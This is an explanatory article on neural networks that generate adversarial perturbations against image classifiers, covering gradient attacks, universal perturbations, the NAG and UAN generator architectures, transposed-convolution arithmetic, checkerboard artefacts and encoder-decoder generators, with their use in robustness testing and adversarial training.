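# Neural network generators that produce adversarial image perturbations

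## What a perturbation generator does and why one would train it

A perturbation generator is a neural network that outputs a faint pattern the same size as an image. Adding the pattern to the image makes an image classifier mislabel it. The classifier is also a neural network, which takes an image and outputs a label such as "teapot" or "hamster". Researchers began training perturbation generators in 2017 as a faster replacement for methods that run a new search for each pattern.

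Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) give a typical case in *NAG*. The input is a photograph of a horned viper, with 224 × 224 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. VGG-19, which classifies photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, labels it correctly. The generator outputs an array of the same shape, with every number between −10 and 10. Adding this array leaves the photograph looking almost unchanged to a person, but VGG-19 now labels it "hyena". Patterns from generators trained against three other classifiers led to the labels "terrier", "hamper" and "chiton" (a kind of mollusc) for the same photograph.

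### Terms and measures

The array of small changes is called the perturbation, δ, and the limit on its size, as measured by a norm, is the budget, ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change anywhere in the array, so the viper pattern has an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Much of this literature uses an ℓ∞ budget of 10 or an ℓ2 budget of 2000, following Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They chose both budgets to be small compared with the norms of the photographs, which average about 250 (ℓ∞) and 50,000 (ℓ2).

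An ℓ2 length of 2000, spread evenly over 150,528 numbers, changes each by about 5 levels, half of what the ℓ∞ budget permits. But the ℓ2 budget also allows large changes in one corner if the rest of the image stays nearly untouched. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) observed this difference in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*. Under the ℓ2 budget, their generator put a bird-like shape in the top left of the picture, and under the ℓ∞ budget it spread the change over the whole image.

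An attacker computes an image-dependent perturbation separately for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern meant to fool the classifier on most images. The viper pattern was universal because the generator produced it without the photograph as input. Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives one wrong label chosen by the attacker, called the target class.

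Computing a perturbation usually requires gradients, which measure how strongly and in which direction a small change to each input number would move the classifier's output. The surrogate classifier supplies these gradients while its weights stay fixed. The victim classifier is the one used to test the finished perturbation. In the white-box case, the surrogate and victim are the same network. When they differ, the attack depends on transfer, which is the success of a perturbation on a classifier that wasn't used to make it.

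Two rates measure success. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. The attack success rate is the share of perturbed images whose predicted label differs from the true one, so it also counts images that the classifier misclassified even without the perturbation. The two rates usually differ slightly. For one attack on the classifier VGG-16, Poursaeed and colleagues reported a fooling rate of 66.9% and a remaining accuracy of 30.0%, so the attack success rate was 70.0%.

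### Finding a pattern by search

Before generators, attackers optimised the pixels directly. The cheapest way is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Let x be the image, y its true label, θ the classifier's weights and J the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's output moves away from y. FGSM sets

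δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

That is, compute the gradient once, then move every pixel value up or down by the full budget, whichever direction raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. A linear model multiplies the input by a weight vector w, so adding δ shifts the output by w·δ. Choosing δ = ε · sign(w) makes every term of that product positive. With n input numbers and an average weight magnitude m, the output shifts by εmn. The effect of δ therefore grows in proportion to n, which is 150,528 for the viper photograph, while its ℓ∞ size stays at ε. The argument extends to deep networks, which are nonlinear, as long as they are roughly linear over short distances. On handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

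The obvious refinement is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used

x(t+1) = Clip( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x(t), y)) ),

where Clip returns any pixel that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the permitted range. They set α to one level out of 255 and ran 20 steps for ε = 16. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applies the same kind of update from a random starting point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at many distinct perturbations with nearly equal loss, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much better ones.

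Taking more gradient steps can make an attack more successful on the surrogate but less successful on other networks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that one FGSM step with a budget of 16 levels had an attack success rate of 49.2% on the surrogate, a ResNet-50, while ten smaller steps reached 99.6%. On VGG-16, which had supplied no gradients, the single step succeeded 54.6% of the time and the ten steps 36.5%, because the longer search had fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of the ResNet-50.

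All these iterative attacks start again from nothing for each new image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that an attacker need not do so, because one pattern can serve for most images. Their algorithm builds it as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation v of all zeros and a set of training images.
2. Take the next image and add v. If the label has already changed, move on.
3. If it has not, compute the smallest extra step that carries this image across the classifier's decision boundary, the surface in image space where the label changes. Add the step to v.
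4. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back, replacing it with the nearest array that fits.
5. Pass over the set repeatedly until the fooling rate on it reaches a chosen threshold.

With 10,000 training images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the patterns fooled six classifiers on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 images that the algorithm had not used. On the classifier CaffeNet, a universal pattern of ℓ2 length 2000 fooled about 85% of images, while random noise of the same length fooled only 10%, so size alone does not explain the effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that universal patterns work because different regions of the decision boundary are correlated. They collected the shortest boundary-crossing step for many images and found that these steps shared a small number of directions. A random vector built from the 100 leading directions fooled nearly 38% of new images.

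### Paying for the search once

A generator moves optimisation from the time of attack to an earlier training phase. During training, the generator G outputs a perturbation, and the surrogate classifies a training image with that perturbation added. A loss function measures how well the perturbation worked, and its gradient passes back through the surrogate to G. Only G's weights change. After training, G produces each new perturbation in one forward pass, without gradients or access to the surrogate.

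The computation a generator saves depends on the kind of perturbation. An image-dependent generator takes the image x as input and outputs G(x), so it saves computation on every new image. For universal perturbations, the earlier algorithm already produces one pattern that can be used on all images, so a generator saves computation only when new patterns are needed. It takes a short random code z, typically 10 or 100 numbers, and each new code yields another universal pattern without running the algorithm again.

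A trained generator is much faster than an optimisation-based attack. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) took over three hours to produce 1,000 perturbed images with an optimisation-based attack, 0.06 seconds with FGSM and under 0.01 seconds with their generator. Poursaeed and colleagues measured 0.28 milliseconds per image for their generator on a graphics processor of the time. A generator can be faster than FGSM because it needs only a forward pass, while FGSM has to run the classifier forwards and backwards. This advantage holds as long as the generator is not much larger than the classifier.

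None of these timings includes training. Mopuri and colleagues trained on 10,000 images, and their generators stopped improving after 60 to 70 passes over the set, which is at least 600,000 perturbed images. If an image-dependent generator needs about as much training, a 20-step iterative attack could perturb about 30,000 images with the same number of gradient computations. Anyone who needs to perturb a few thousand images once is better off with the iterative attack.

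An image-dependent generator can also be less effective than a universal perturbation. Against VGG-16, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the image-dependent generator of Poursaeed and colleagues had a fooling rate of 80.8%, below the 83.7% of their own universal pattern. The shortfall must come from training, because a network that receives the image could in principle ignore it and output the universal pattern every time. Against Inception-v3, the image-dependent generator did much better than the universal pattern, at 98.3% to 82.7%.

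### How the method developed

The main designs appeared within a year. In March 2017 Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks that alter an image so that a classifier gives it a chosen wrong label. They cited the precedent of artistic style transfer, where a single pass through a trained network had recently replaced gradient descent on each picture. In August Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a network to produce universal perturbations from a random code of 100 numbers. Two groups followed in December. Poursaeed and colleagues covered universal and image-dependent perturbations, targeted and untargeted, in one framework, while Mopuri and colleagues added a loss term that rewards variety among the patterns. Mopuri and colleagues presented theirs as the first generative model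 of the distribution of perturbations, though Hayes and Danezis had mapped random codes to universal patterns four months earlier. Xiao and colleagues published AdvGAN in January 2018. Generators have since become standard, and Wang and colleagues list them as one of six classes of transfer attack. The strongest of the seven generative methods they tested averaged 75% success over eight classifiers and five defences, against 28% for repeated FGSM. Some attacks from other classes scored higher, so strength alone does not justify training a generator.

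### What generative adversarial networks contributed

Several of these designs borrow from the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for producing realistic images. A GAN has two networks. The generator turns a random code into an image, and the discriminator estimates how likely an image is to be a real photograph. The discriminator learns to distinguish photographs from generated images, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as real, until the generated images resemble the photographs.

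Hayes and Danezis, and Mopuri and colleagues, kept the first half of this arrangement nearly unchanged. Their generators turn a random code into an image-sized array through a stack of transposed convolutions (learned layers that enlarge an array). The generator still learns from gradients passed back through a second network, but that network is now the surrogate classifier, already trained and with its weights frozen, rather than a discriminator that trains alongside the generator.

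The change is needed because nobody has a collection of good perturbations to show a discriminator, whereas a GAN has photographs to imitate. Mopuri and colleagues note that the only known attribute of the wanted output is that it fools the classifier, which can be checked with the classifier itself. This makes training simpler. GAN training updates two competing networks and is often unstable, whereas here only the generator is trained, with one loss and a fixed classifier. The drawback of having no examples is that the generator has no variety to reproduce. If it is judged only on fooling the classifier, it can achieve a low loss by producing the same pattern for every code, which is why Mopuri and colleagues added their variety term.

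AdvGAN is the exception. Xiao and colleagues used a trained discriminator alongside the fixed classifier to compare perturbed images with clean ones. This is possible without sample perturbations because there are plenty of clean images for the perturbed ones to resemble. Results differ on whether the discriminator helps. On handwritten digits, with the same perturbation budget, Xiao and colleagues measured a success rate of 98.3% with the discriminator and 91.1% without it. Poursaeed and colleagues added a discriminator's loss to the fooling loss for universal patterns and got worse results. Both findings may be right, because AdvGAN can adapt its pattern to each image, which leaves more room to fool the classifier and still look natural. A universal pattern has to look natural on every image at once, and any part of the budget used for realism is unavailable for fooling the classifier.

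### Who trains them

People who test the robustness of classifiers are the most direct users. They may have to perturb very large image sets, or a stream of images that changes too fast for an attack that takes minutes per image. They may also have access to the classifier's weights for only a limited time. Xiao and colleagues call this last situation "semi-whitebox", meaning that the attacker needs the classifier only while training the generator.

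Other researchers study the patterns to learn about classifiers. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained a generator to push every image towards one target class, the resulting universal pattern contained shapes resembling that class, which suggests that the classifier responds to such shapes wherever they appear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their untargeted patterns sent most images to a few "dominant" labels, and they hypothesized that these labels occupy large regions of image space. A single pattern is weak evidence for such claims. According to the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020), the main advantage of generators over the original algorithm is that they learn a distribution of patterns.

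Defenders need perturbations in bulk, above all for adversarial training, in which a classifier trains on perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the classifier's loss, E is the average over images, and δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier to withstand it. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to run afresh throughout training, and its speed decides whether the method is affordable. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical with FGSM, cutting a network's error on FGSM-perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Other defences have a similar appetite. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a network to remove universal patterns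 from images, and had to devise a way of synthesising enough patterns to train it on.

A generator could supply such patterns with very little computation, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, recommends the diversity of its output for adversarial training. But a generator trained against one set of weights becomes outdated as the classifier improves. The review therefore proposes training the two against each other, so that the generator would again face a changing classifier instead of a frozen one. An early experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggests that training on a fixed set of patterns helps little. They retrained the classifier VGG-F on images carrying patterns from a pool of ten, then computed a new universal perturbation against the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. After a second round, with ten new patterns,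 it was 80.0%.

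## From a short code to a full-size pattern

A generator of universal perturbations starts from a code of 10 or 100 random numbers and must output 150,528 numbers. A single dense layer, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, could do this with only about 1.5 million weights for a code of 10. But its output would always be a constant pattern plus a mixture of ten fixed patterns, and the code would set only the proportions of the mixture. A more flexible network needs several layers with nonlinear functions between them, and wide dense layers at full image size need a very large number of weights. Most image generators therefore enlarge a small array in stages, usually with transposed convolution.

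### Transposed convolution by hand

An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over its input and computes a weighted sum at each stop. The stride is the distance between stops, so a stride of 2 roughly halves the array's height and width. A transposed convolution reverses these connections. It multiplies the whole kernel by each input number, places the resulting copies one stride apart, and adds the numbers where copies overlap.

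Take the input (1, 3), the kernel (1, 2, 1) and a stride of 2:

| Position in the output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel times 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Kernel times 3 | | | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The two copies overlap only in the middle, where 1 and 3 add up to 4. Cropping one value at each end leaves (2, 4, 6). The setting that controls this crop is called padding, which is confusing because padding in an ordinary convolution adds zeros around the input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a padding of 1 in a transposed convolution removes the first and last rows and columns of the output.

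The name "transposed" comes from matrix algebra. In *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, Dumoulin and Visin (2016) write a convolution as multiplication by a matrix C that is mostly zeros. For the kernel above, C has the rows (1, 2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2, 1), and it turns five numbers into two. The transpose of C turns two numbers into five, and multiplying it by (1, 3) gives (1, 2, 4, 6, 3) again. Many papers call the operation "deconvolution", but Dumoulin and Visin advise against that name because it suggests an inverse. Transposed convolution restores the shape of the array but not its values. For example, convolving (1, 2, 4, 6, 3) with the same kernel and stride gives (9, 19), not the original (1, 3).

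Training any convolutional network also uses the transpose of C, which carries gradients backwards through a convolution. Gradients travelling back through the surrogate classifier to the generator pass through one transposed convolution for every convolution in the classifier.

The size of the output follows from how the copies lie. The last copy starts (input − 1) strides from the beginning and extends one kernel width further, and padding then trims both ends:

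output = (input − 1) · stride − 2 · padding + kernel + output padding.

For the worked example, this gives (2 − 1) · 2 + 3 = 5 without padding, and 3 with a padding of 1. The last term, the output padding, is needed because a convolution can shrink arrays of different lengths to the same length. With kernel 3, stride 2 and padding 1, arrays of 11 and 12 both shrink to 6. Going back from 6, the formula gives 11 with no output padding and 12 with an output padding of 1. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *ConvTranspose2d*, a widely used implementation, output padding only enlarges the output on one side and does not fill it with zeros. In the worked example, it keeps the final 3 from being cropped, so the output is (2, 4, 6, 3), twice as long as the input. In lecture slides that work the same example in letters, Batra also crops a single value to double the length exactly.

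For images, the kernel is a square and the copies overlap along both axes. Each layer also holds a stack of arrays, called maps or channels. The layer has a separate kernel for every pair of input map and output map, and each output map is the sum of the contributions from all the input maps. The number of weights is therefore

input maps × output maps × kernel height × kernel width.

The height and width of the maps do not enter into it, because the same kernel serves at every position.

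### The NAG network

The generator of Mopuri and colleagues begins with a dense layer that turns the 10-number code into 7,168 numbers, arranged as 448 maps of 4 × 4. The table in the paper's appendix lists seven transposed convolutions after this layer. It doesn't include kernel sizes, so the weight counts below are based on an assumed size of 3 × 3. They exclude the few thousand weights of other kinds.

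| Layer | Output: maps × height × width | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 448 × 4 × 4 | 71,680 |
| Transposed convolution | 256 × 7 × 7 | 1,032,192 |
| Transposed convolution | 128 × 14 × 14 | 294,912 |
| Transposed convolution | 64 × 28 × 28 | 73,728 |
| Transposed convolution | 64 × 56 × 56 | 36,864 |
| Transposed convolution | 64 × 112 × 112 | 36,864 |
| Transposed convolution | 64 × 224 × 224 | 36,864 |
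| Transposed convolution | 3 × 224 × 224 | 1,728 |

The total is about 1.6 million weights, or 4.3 million if the kernels are 5 × 5. A tanh function, multiplied by 10, then keeps every output value between −10 and 10.

The sizes come from repeatedly halving the final size, 224. Five halvings give 7, and a sixth gives 3.5, which rounds up to 4. With kernel 3, stride 2 and padding 1, the formula gives an output size of 7 for an input size of 4 with no output padding, and every later doubling needs an output padding of 1. The last layer has a stride of 1 and only reduces 64 maps to the three colour channels.

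Early layers set the broad layout of the pattern, and later layers set the fine texture. With 3 × 3 kernels, changing one number in a 4 × 4 map can affect a patch up to 129 pixels wide in the finished pattern, more than half its width, while changing one in a 112 × 112 map affects a patch only 5 pixels wide.

The body of the paper describes a different network, with five transposed convolutions instead of seven. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) repeats the count of five. An unofficial re-implementation, *NAG Pytorch*, replaces the dense layer with a transposed convolution and adds five more, all with 4 × 4 kernels. The padding in its code produces maps of size 4, 8, 16, 30 and 58, although the comments list 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The final layer has a stride of 4 and enlarges the map from 58 to 224. This network has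 about 11.3 million weights, several times as many as the one in the appendix.

The difference matters when comparing a new attack with NAG, because a result for "NAG" may come from either network. Hayes and Danezis reported that they could not obtain the source code at the time and failed to replicate the results. They did not say why, so the unclear layer count is only one possible cause. Mopuri and colleagues later gave an address for their code, and the code is a better guide than either description.

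### The UAN network

Hayes and Danezis call their generator a universal adversarial network (UAN). It takes a code of 100 numbers and uses transposed convolutions for only the first half of the process of turning it into a pattern. The paper also omits the kernel sizes, but the map sizes are consistent with 3 × 3 kernels throughout, with no padding in the first layer and stride 2 and padding 1 in the others.

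| Layer | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Transposed convolution | 256 × 3 × 3 | 230,400 |
| Transposed convolution | 128 × 5 × 5 | 294,912 |
| Transposed convolution | 64 × 9 × 9 | 73,728 |
| Transposed convolution | 32 × 17 × 17 | 18,432 |
| Transposed convolution | 3 × 33 × 33 | 864 |
| Dense | 512 | 1,672,704 |
| Dense | 1,024 | 524,288 |
| Dense | 3 × 224 × 224 | 154,140,672 |

The first layer treats the code as 100 maps of one number each. It multiplies each number by a separate 3 × 3 kernel for each of the 256 output maps, then adds the results at the same nine positions in each map. This is the same calculation as a dense layer from 100 numbers to 2,304, so the UAN and NAG begin in the same way, although their first layers have different names.

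After that, each map side goes from n to 2n − 1, giving sizes of 5, 9, 17 and 33. The stack stops at about the size of a picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. Hayes and Danezis used the same network for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, changing only the width of the last dense layer. That layer has about 3.1 million weights for CIFAR-10 and 1,024 × 150,528, or about 154 million, for ImageNet, where it makes up 98% of the network.

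### Dense and convolutional endings

At four bytes per weight, the last dense layer takes up about 617 megabytes. Training also requires storing a gradient for every weight and, with an optimiser such as Adam, two running averages for each. This layer alone then needs about 2.5 gigabytes on a graphics processor that must also hold the surrogate classifier. The last layer of NAG produces an output of the same size from 1,728 weights.

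A convolutional ending can be so small because its design assumes that each output number depends only on a small neighbourhood in the maps below it, and that the same kernels are useful everywhere. A texture learned for one corner is therefore available in all of them. A dense layer makes neither assumption. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in one fixed order, a dense layer could learn the shuffled patterns as easily as the originals, but a convolutional layer would have difficulty because neighbouring pixels would no longer be related.

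Both assumptions are reasonable for perturbations. The attacked classifiers are also built from convolutions, so a texture that disturbs a classifier in one part of the image will often disturb it in another. The patterns that Mopuri and colleagues describe consist of repeated circles, waves and curtain-like folds, but this is weak evidence for the assumptions because a convolutional generator tends to produce repeating textures whether or not they fool a classifier best.

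NAG needs fewer weights than the UAN, and less memory to store them, but it does more arithmetic because a convolutional layer uses each weight at every position, whereas a dense layer uses each weight once per pattern. With 3 × 3 kernels, the NAG layer that goes from 112 × 112 to 224 × 224 performs about 460 million multiplications, three times as many as the UAN's last dense layer. The complete networks perform about 740 million for NAG and 160 million for the UAN. The largest array inside NAG holds 3.2 million numbers, 21 times as many as the finished pattern, and training has to store such an array for every code in the batch.

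The UAN's dense last layer limits the patterns it can produce. Each of the 1,024 numbers entering that layer multiplies one fixed, full-size pattern, and the output is the sum of these scaled patterns plus a constant. In effect, training produces 1,024 patterns, and the earlier layers only set how much of each to use.

It is hard to say which ending makes the stronger attack. Hayes and Danezis compared the published results at an ℓ∞ budget of 10. Against VGG-19, the UAN had an error rate of 84.6% on perturbed images and NAG had a fooling rate of 83.8%. Against GoogLeNet, the figures were 80.9% and 90.4%. Roughly a hundred times as many weights therefore brought no consistent advantage, but error rates and fooling rates are different measures, and the two generators also had different loss functions and training images.

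Later results do not separate these influences either. Zhang and colleagues used a generator that shrinks an array of random numbers and then enlarges it with three transposed convolutions. With almost the same budget, it succeeded on 94.8% of images against VGG-19 and 90.6% against GoogLeNet. But they also changed the loss function, and in their CIFAR-10 test the new loss gave better results than the standard one for most of the training run, so their improvement over NAG can't be credited to the architecture alone.

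### Normalisation and ReLU

Between the layers, both networks apply batch normalisation and then a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Convolutions and dense layers are both linear, and a chain of linear layers is equivalent to a single one. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function, the whole network would again only mix ten fixed patterns before the tanh.

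Batch normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. For each map, it computes the mean μ and variance σ² over all positions and all examples in the current batch, and replaces each value x with

γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β,

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. The need for this grows with the number of layers. If each of seven layers doubled the typical size of its input, the result would be 128 times too large, and if each halved it, 128 times too small. Values that are far too large are especially harmful in front of a tanh, which is almost flat there and passes back almost no gradient.

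This combination is the standard building block of image generators. The version in Dive into Deep Learning's *Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* is a transposed convolution with kernel 4, stride 2 and padding 1, followed by batch normalisation and ReLU. By the size formula, these settings double the height and width of any feature map. The last layer of a perturbation generator omits batch normalisation and ReLU. ReLU would set every negative value to zero, so the generator could only brighten pixels.

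With ordinary batch normalisation, the pattern for one code during training depends on which other codes are in the batch. Mopuri and colleagues used virtual batch normalisation, which takes its statistics mainly from a reference batch chosen once at the start. Zhang and colleagues fed their generator one random input at a time and used instance normalisation, which computes the statistics separately for each example. Batch normalisation would not work in the UAN's dense layers with a single code per batch, because each unit would have only one value, which would equal the mean and be normalised to zero for every code.

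### Ten numbers, ten dimensions

A code of 10 numbers limits the patterns a generator can produce, however large the network is. If nine of the numbers stay fixed while the tenth varies smoothly, the pattern also changes smoothly and traces a curve through the space of all possible arrays of 150,528 numbers. If two code numbers vary, the patterns form a two-dimensional surface, which can bend. If all ten vary, the patterns form a surface of at most 10 dimensions.

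The argument can be made more exact. Once training is over and the normalisation statistics are fixed, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches, the network up to the final tanh computes

A·z + b,

where z is the code, b is a constant array and A is a matrix with 150,528 rows and 10 columns. A matrix with 10 columns can move the output in at most 10 independent directions. When a ReLU switches, A and b change, so the surface bends. The patterns as a whole therefore do not have to lie in one flat 10-dimensional space, and ReLU is what gives the generator this freedom. For the UAN the surface has at most 100 dimensions. Before the pattern is scaled to the budget, that surface also lies within the flat space spanned by the 1,024 patterns of the last layer.

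Such a generator can produce almost none of the perturbations within the budget. But a universal attack needs only one good pattern, and training can move the whole surface to where good patterns lie. Mopuri and colleagues also tried codes of 50 and 100 numbers and found fooling rates very close to those for 10. Fooling rates don't measure whether a longer code makes the patterns more varied. A longer code adds few weights. With 100 numbers instead of 10, the first layer of NAG would have 716,800 weights instead of 71,680.

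### Checkerboard artefacts

Transposed convolution has a well-known flaw, which shows up when the input is constant. Take the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and a stride of 2, with every kernel weight equal to 1:

| Kernel | Output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 |

With a stride of 2 and a kernel of 3, every second output position receives two copies and the positions between them receive one, so a flat input turns into stripes. With a kernel of 4, every position away from the ends receives two. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that the overlap is uneven whenever the stride does not divide the kernel size. In two dimensions, the unevenness of the two axes multiplies. With a 3 × 3 kernel and the same stride, some pixels receive four copies and others only one, producing a faint checkerboard.

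Training can in principle remove the stripes. The kernel (1, 2, 1) from the first example turns the same constant input into 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, which is flat apart from the ends because the kernel's outer weights add up to the middle one. For a stride of 2, the odd-numbered weights must have the same sum as the even-numbered ones. An even overlap does not guarantee this, since the kernel (1, 2, 1, 2) has a width of 4 but its output alternates between 2 and 4 away from the ends.

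Odena and colleagues found that networks with uneven overlap do not learn to avoid the pattern completely, and that networks with even overlap often learn kernels that cause a milder version of it. They also saw the artefacts in the output of untrained generators with random weights, so the layer itself must be a cause. Stacked layers often make the problem worse by adding artefacts at several scales. A final layer with a stride of 1 dampens the artefacts but does not always remove them.

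NAG ends with such a layer, which should help. Its tanh also evens out large values. Inputs that alternate between 2 and 4 come out as about 9.6 and 10.0 after multiplication by 10. In the UAN, four layers in a row have uneven overlap if the kernels are 3 × 3. The dense layers that follow connect every position to every other, so a checkerboard in the 33 × 33 maps does not carry over directly to the finished pattern.

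### Resizing before convolving

As a remedy, Odena and colleagues recommend resizing the map by a fixed rule and then applying an ordinary learned convolution with a stride of 1. Nearest-neighbour resizing, which repeats each value so that (1, 3) becomes (1, 1, 3, 3), worked best for them. A constant map stays constant when resized, and a convolution with a stride of 1 computes the same weighted sum at every position away from the edges, so no kernel can turn a constant map into stripes there.

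Resizing followed by convolution is itself a restricted form of transposed convolution. Repeating each value twice and then applying a kernel with the weights a, b and c has the same effect as a transposed convolution with stride 2 and the four weights

(a, a + b, b + c, c).

The first and third weights add up to a + b + c, and so do the second and fourth, so the condition for a flat output always holds. The method has three free weights along each axis instead of four. It also takes more arithmetic, because the convolution runs on the enlarged map, which has four times as many positions.

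Odena and colleagues tested the method on GANs. When the last two layers used transposed convolutions and the others used resizing, the images had artefacts that repeated every 2 and every 4 pixels. When only the last layer used a transposed convolution, the artefacts that repeated every 2 pixels remained. When all the layers used resizing, the images had none of these artefacts.

At least one perturbation generator, UAA-GAN, uses this method. In *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used it to attack image search systems rather than classifiers. These systems look for pictures similar to a query. UAA-GAN takes the query image as input, shrinks it, and enlarges the result in two steps of resizing and convolution. The researchers chose resizing and convolution to make the perturbed images look more realistic, but did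 not test how this affected the attack's strength. The only component they removed for comparison was the discriminator. On one collection of building photographs, the search system's precision score fell from 0.849 to 0.093 with the full method and to 0.091 without the discriminator.

Mopuri and colleagues, Hayes and Danezis, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two ways of enlarging either, so none of these four papers shows whether checkerboards make a perturbation stronger or weaker. Checkerboards could weaken it because a pattern that comes only from the generator's layers is unrelated to the classifier and leaves part of the budget unused at the fainter pixels. They could also strengthen it because a classifier may be unusually sensitive to such patterns. Its gradients pass back to the image through transposed convolutions, so uneven overlap in the classifier gives some pixels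 much larger gradients than their neighbours. Odena and colleagues suggested that small changes to those pixels might have outsized effects, but they had not investigated this.

A second network can impose a checkerboard on a generator. In GAN experiments, when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generator's images had strong artefacts that repeated every 2 pixels, even though its own layers were not prone to producing them. With a stride of 1, the artefacts were very mild. For a perturbation generator, the surrogate classifier takes the discriminator's place. The first layer of ResNet-50 has a 7 × 7 kernel and a stride of 2, so away from the edges some pixels fall under 16 positions of the kernel and others under 9. A generator trained against ResNet-50 might therefore learn to produce a checkerboard however it enlarges its feature maps.

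If that happens, resizing could weaken the attack on the surrogate, because it makes fine alternating patterns harder to produce. It might also improve transfer to classifiers whose first layers have a different stride. An experiment would test both effects by training the same generator twice, changing only the enlargement method, and measuring both versions on the surrogate and several other classifiers.

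## Generators that take an image as input

An encoder-decoder generator takes a photograph as input, whereas NAG and the UAN build universal patterns from a random code. The encoder shrinks the photograph to a stack of smaller feature maps, and the decoder then enlarges them to the original size. The smaller maps replace the random code as the decoder's input.

### The ResNet generator

The most common layout is the ResNet generator, which comes from artistic style transfer. Convolutions with a stride of 2 shrink the photograph, residual blocks transform the resulting feature maps without changing their size, and transposed convolutions enlarge them. For untargeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues used six residual blocks and 50 feature maps in the first layer. They did not list the other sizes, so the table below assumes the usual layout, which halves the width and height twice and uses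 7 × 7 kernels in the first and last layers and 3 × 3 kernels elsewhere.

| Layer | Output: maps × height × width | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, stride 1 | 50 × 224 × 224 | 7,350 |
| Convolution, stride 2 | 100 × 112 × 112 | 45,000 |
| Convolution, stride 2 | 200 × 56 × 56 | 180,000 |
| Six residual blocks | 200 × 56 × 56 | 4,320,000 |
| Transposed convolution, stride 2 | 100 × 112 × 112 | 180,000 |
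| Transposed convolution, stride 2 | 50 × 224 × 224 | 45,000 |
| Convolution, stride 1 | 3 × 224 × 224 | 7,350 |

The total is about 4.8 million weights, and the residual blocks hold 90% of them. A residual block takes a stack of maps x and outputs

x + F(x),

where F consists of two convolutions with normalisation and a ReLU. F only has to learn a correction to x. If F is close to zero, the block passes its input on unchanged, so a designer can add more blocks without disturbing what the earlier layers have computed.

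The blocks also let distant parts of the photograph influence each other. Without them, and ignoring normalisation, each output pixel would depend on a patch of the photograph at most 25 pixels wide. Each block widens the patch by 16 pixels, so six blocks bring it to about 120 pixels, more than half the width of the photograph.

The code in the middle is smaller than the photograph in height and width, but its 200 maps contain 627,200 numbers, four times as many as the photograph. The generator processes maps of this size twelve times, which brings one pass to about 16.5 billion multiplications, 22 times as many as NAG uses for a pattern of the same size.

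### U-Net and its skip connections

The main alternative is the U-Net, which was developed for segmenting biomedical images. It also shrinks the image and enlarges it again, but it adds skip connections between the two halves. At each size, the decoder receives the encoder's maps of that size, stacked with its own. This helps the decoder reproduce fine detail. After three halvings, one position in a map represents a square of 8 × 8 pixels, and the exact place of an edge inside that square is hard to recover. The encoder's larger maps still contain this information, and the skip connections pass it to the decoder.

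A ResNet generator has no such links between encoder and decoder, so everything the decoder receives has passed through the 56 × 56 maps. The additions inside its residual blocks are also called skip connections, but they only bypass two convolutions at the same resolution.

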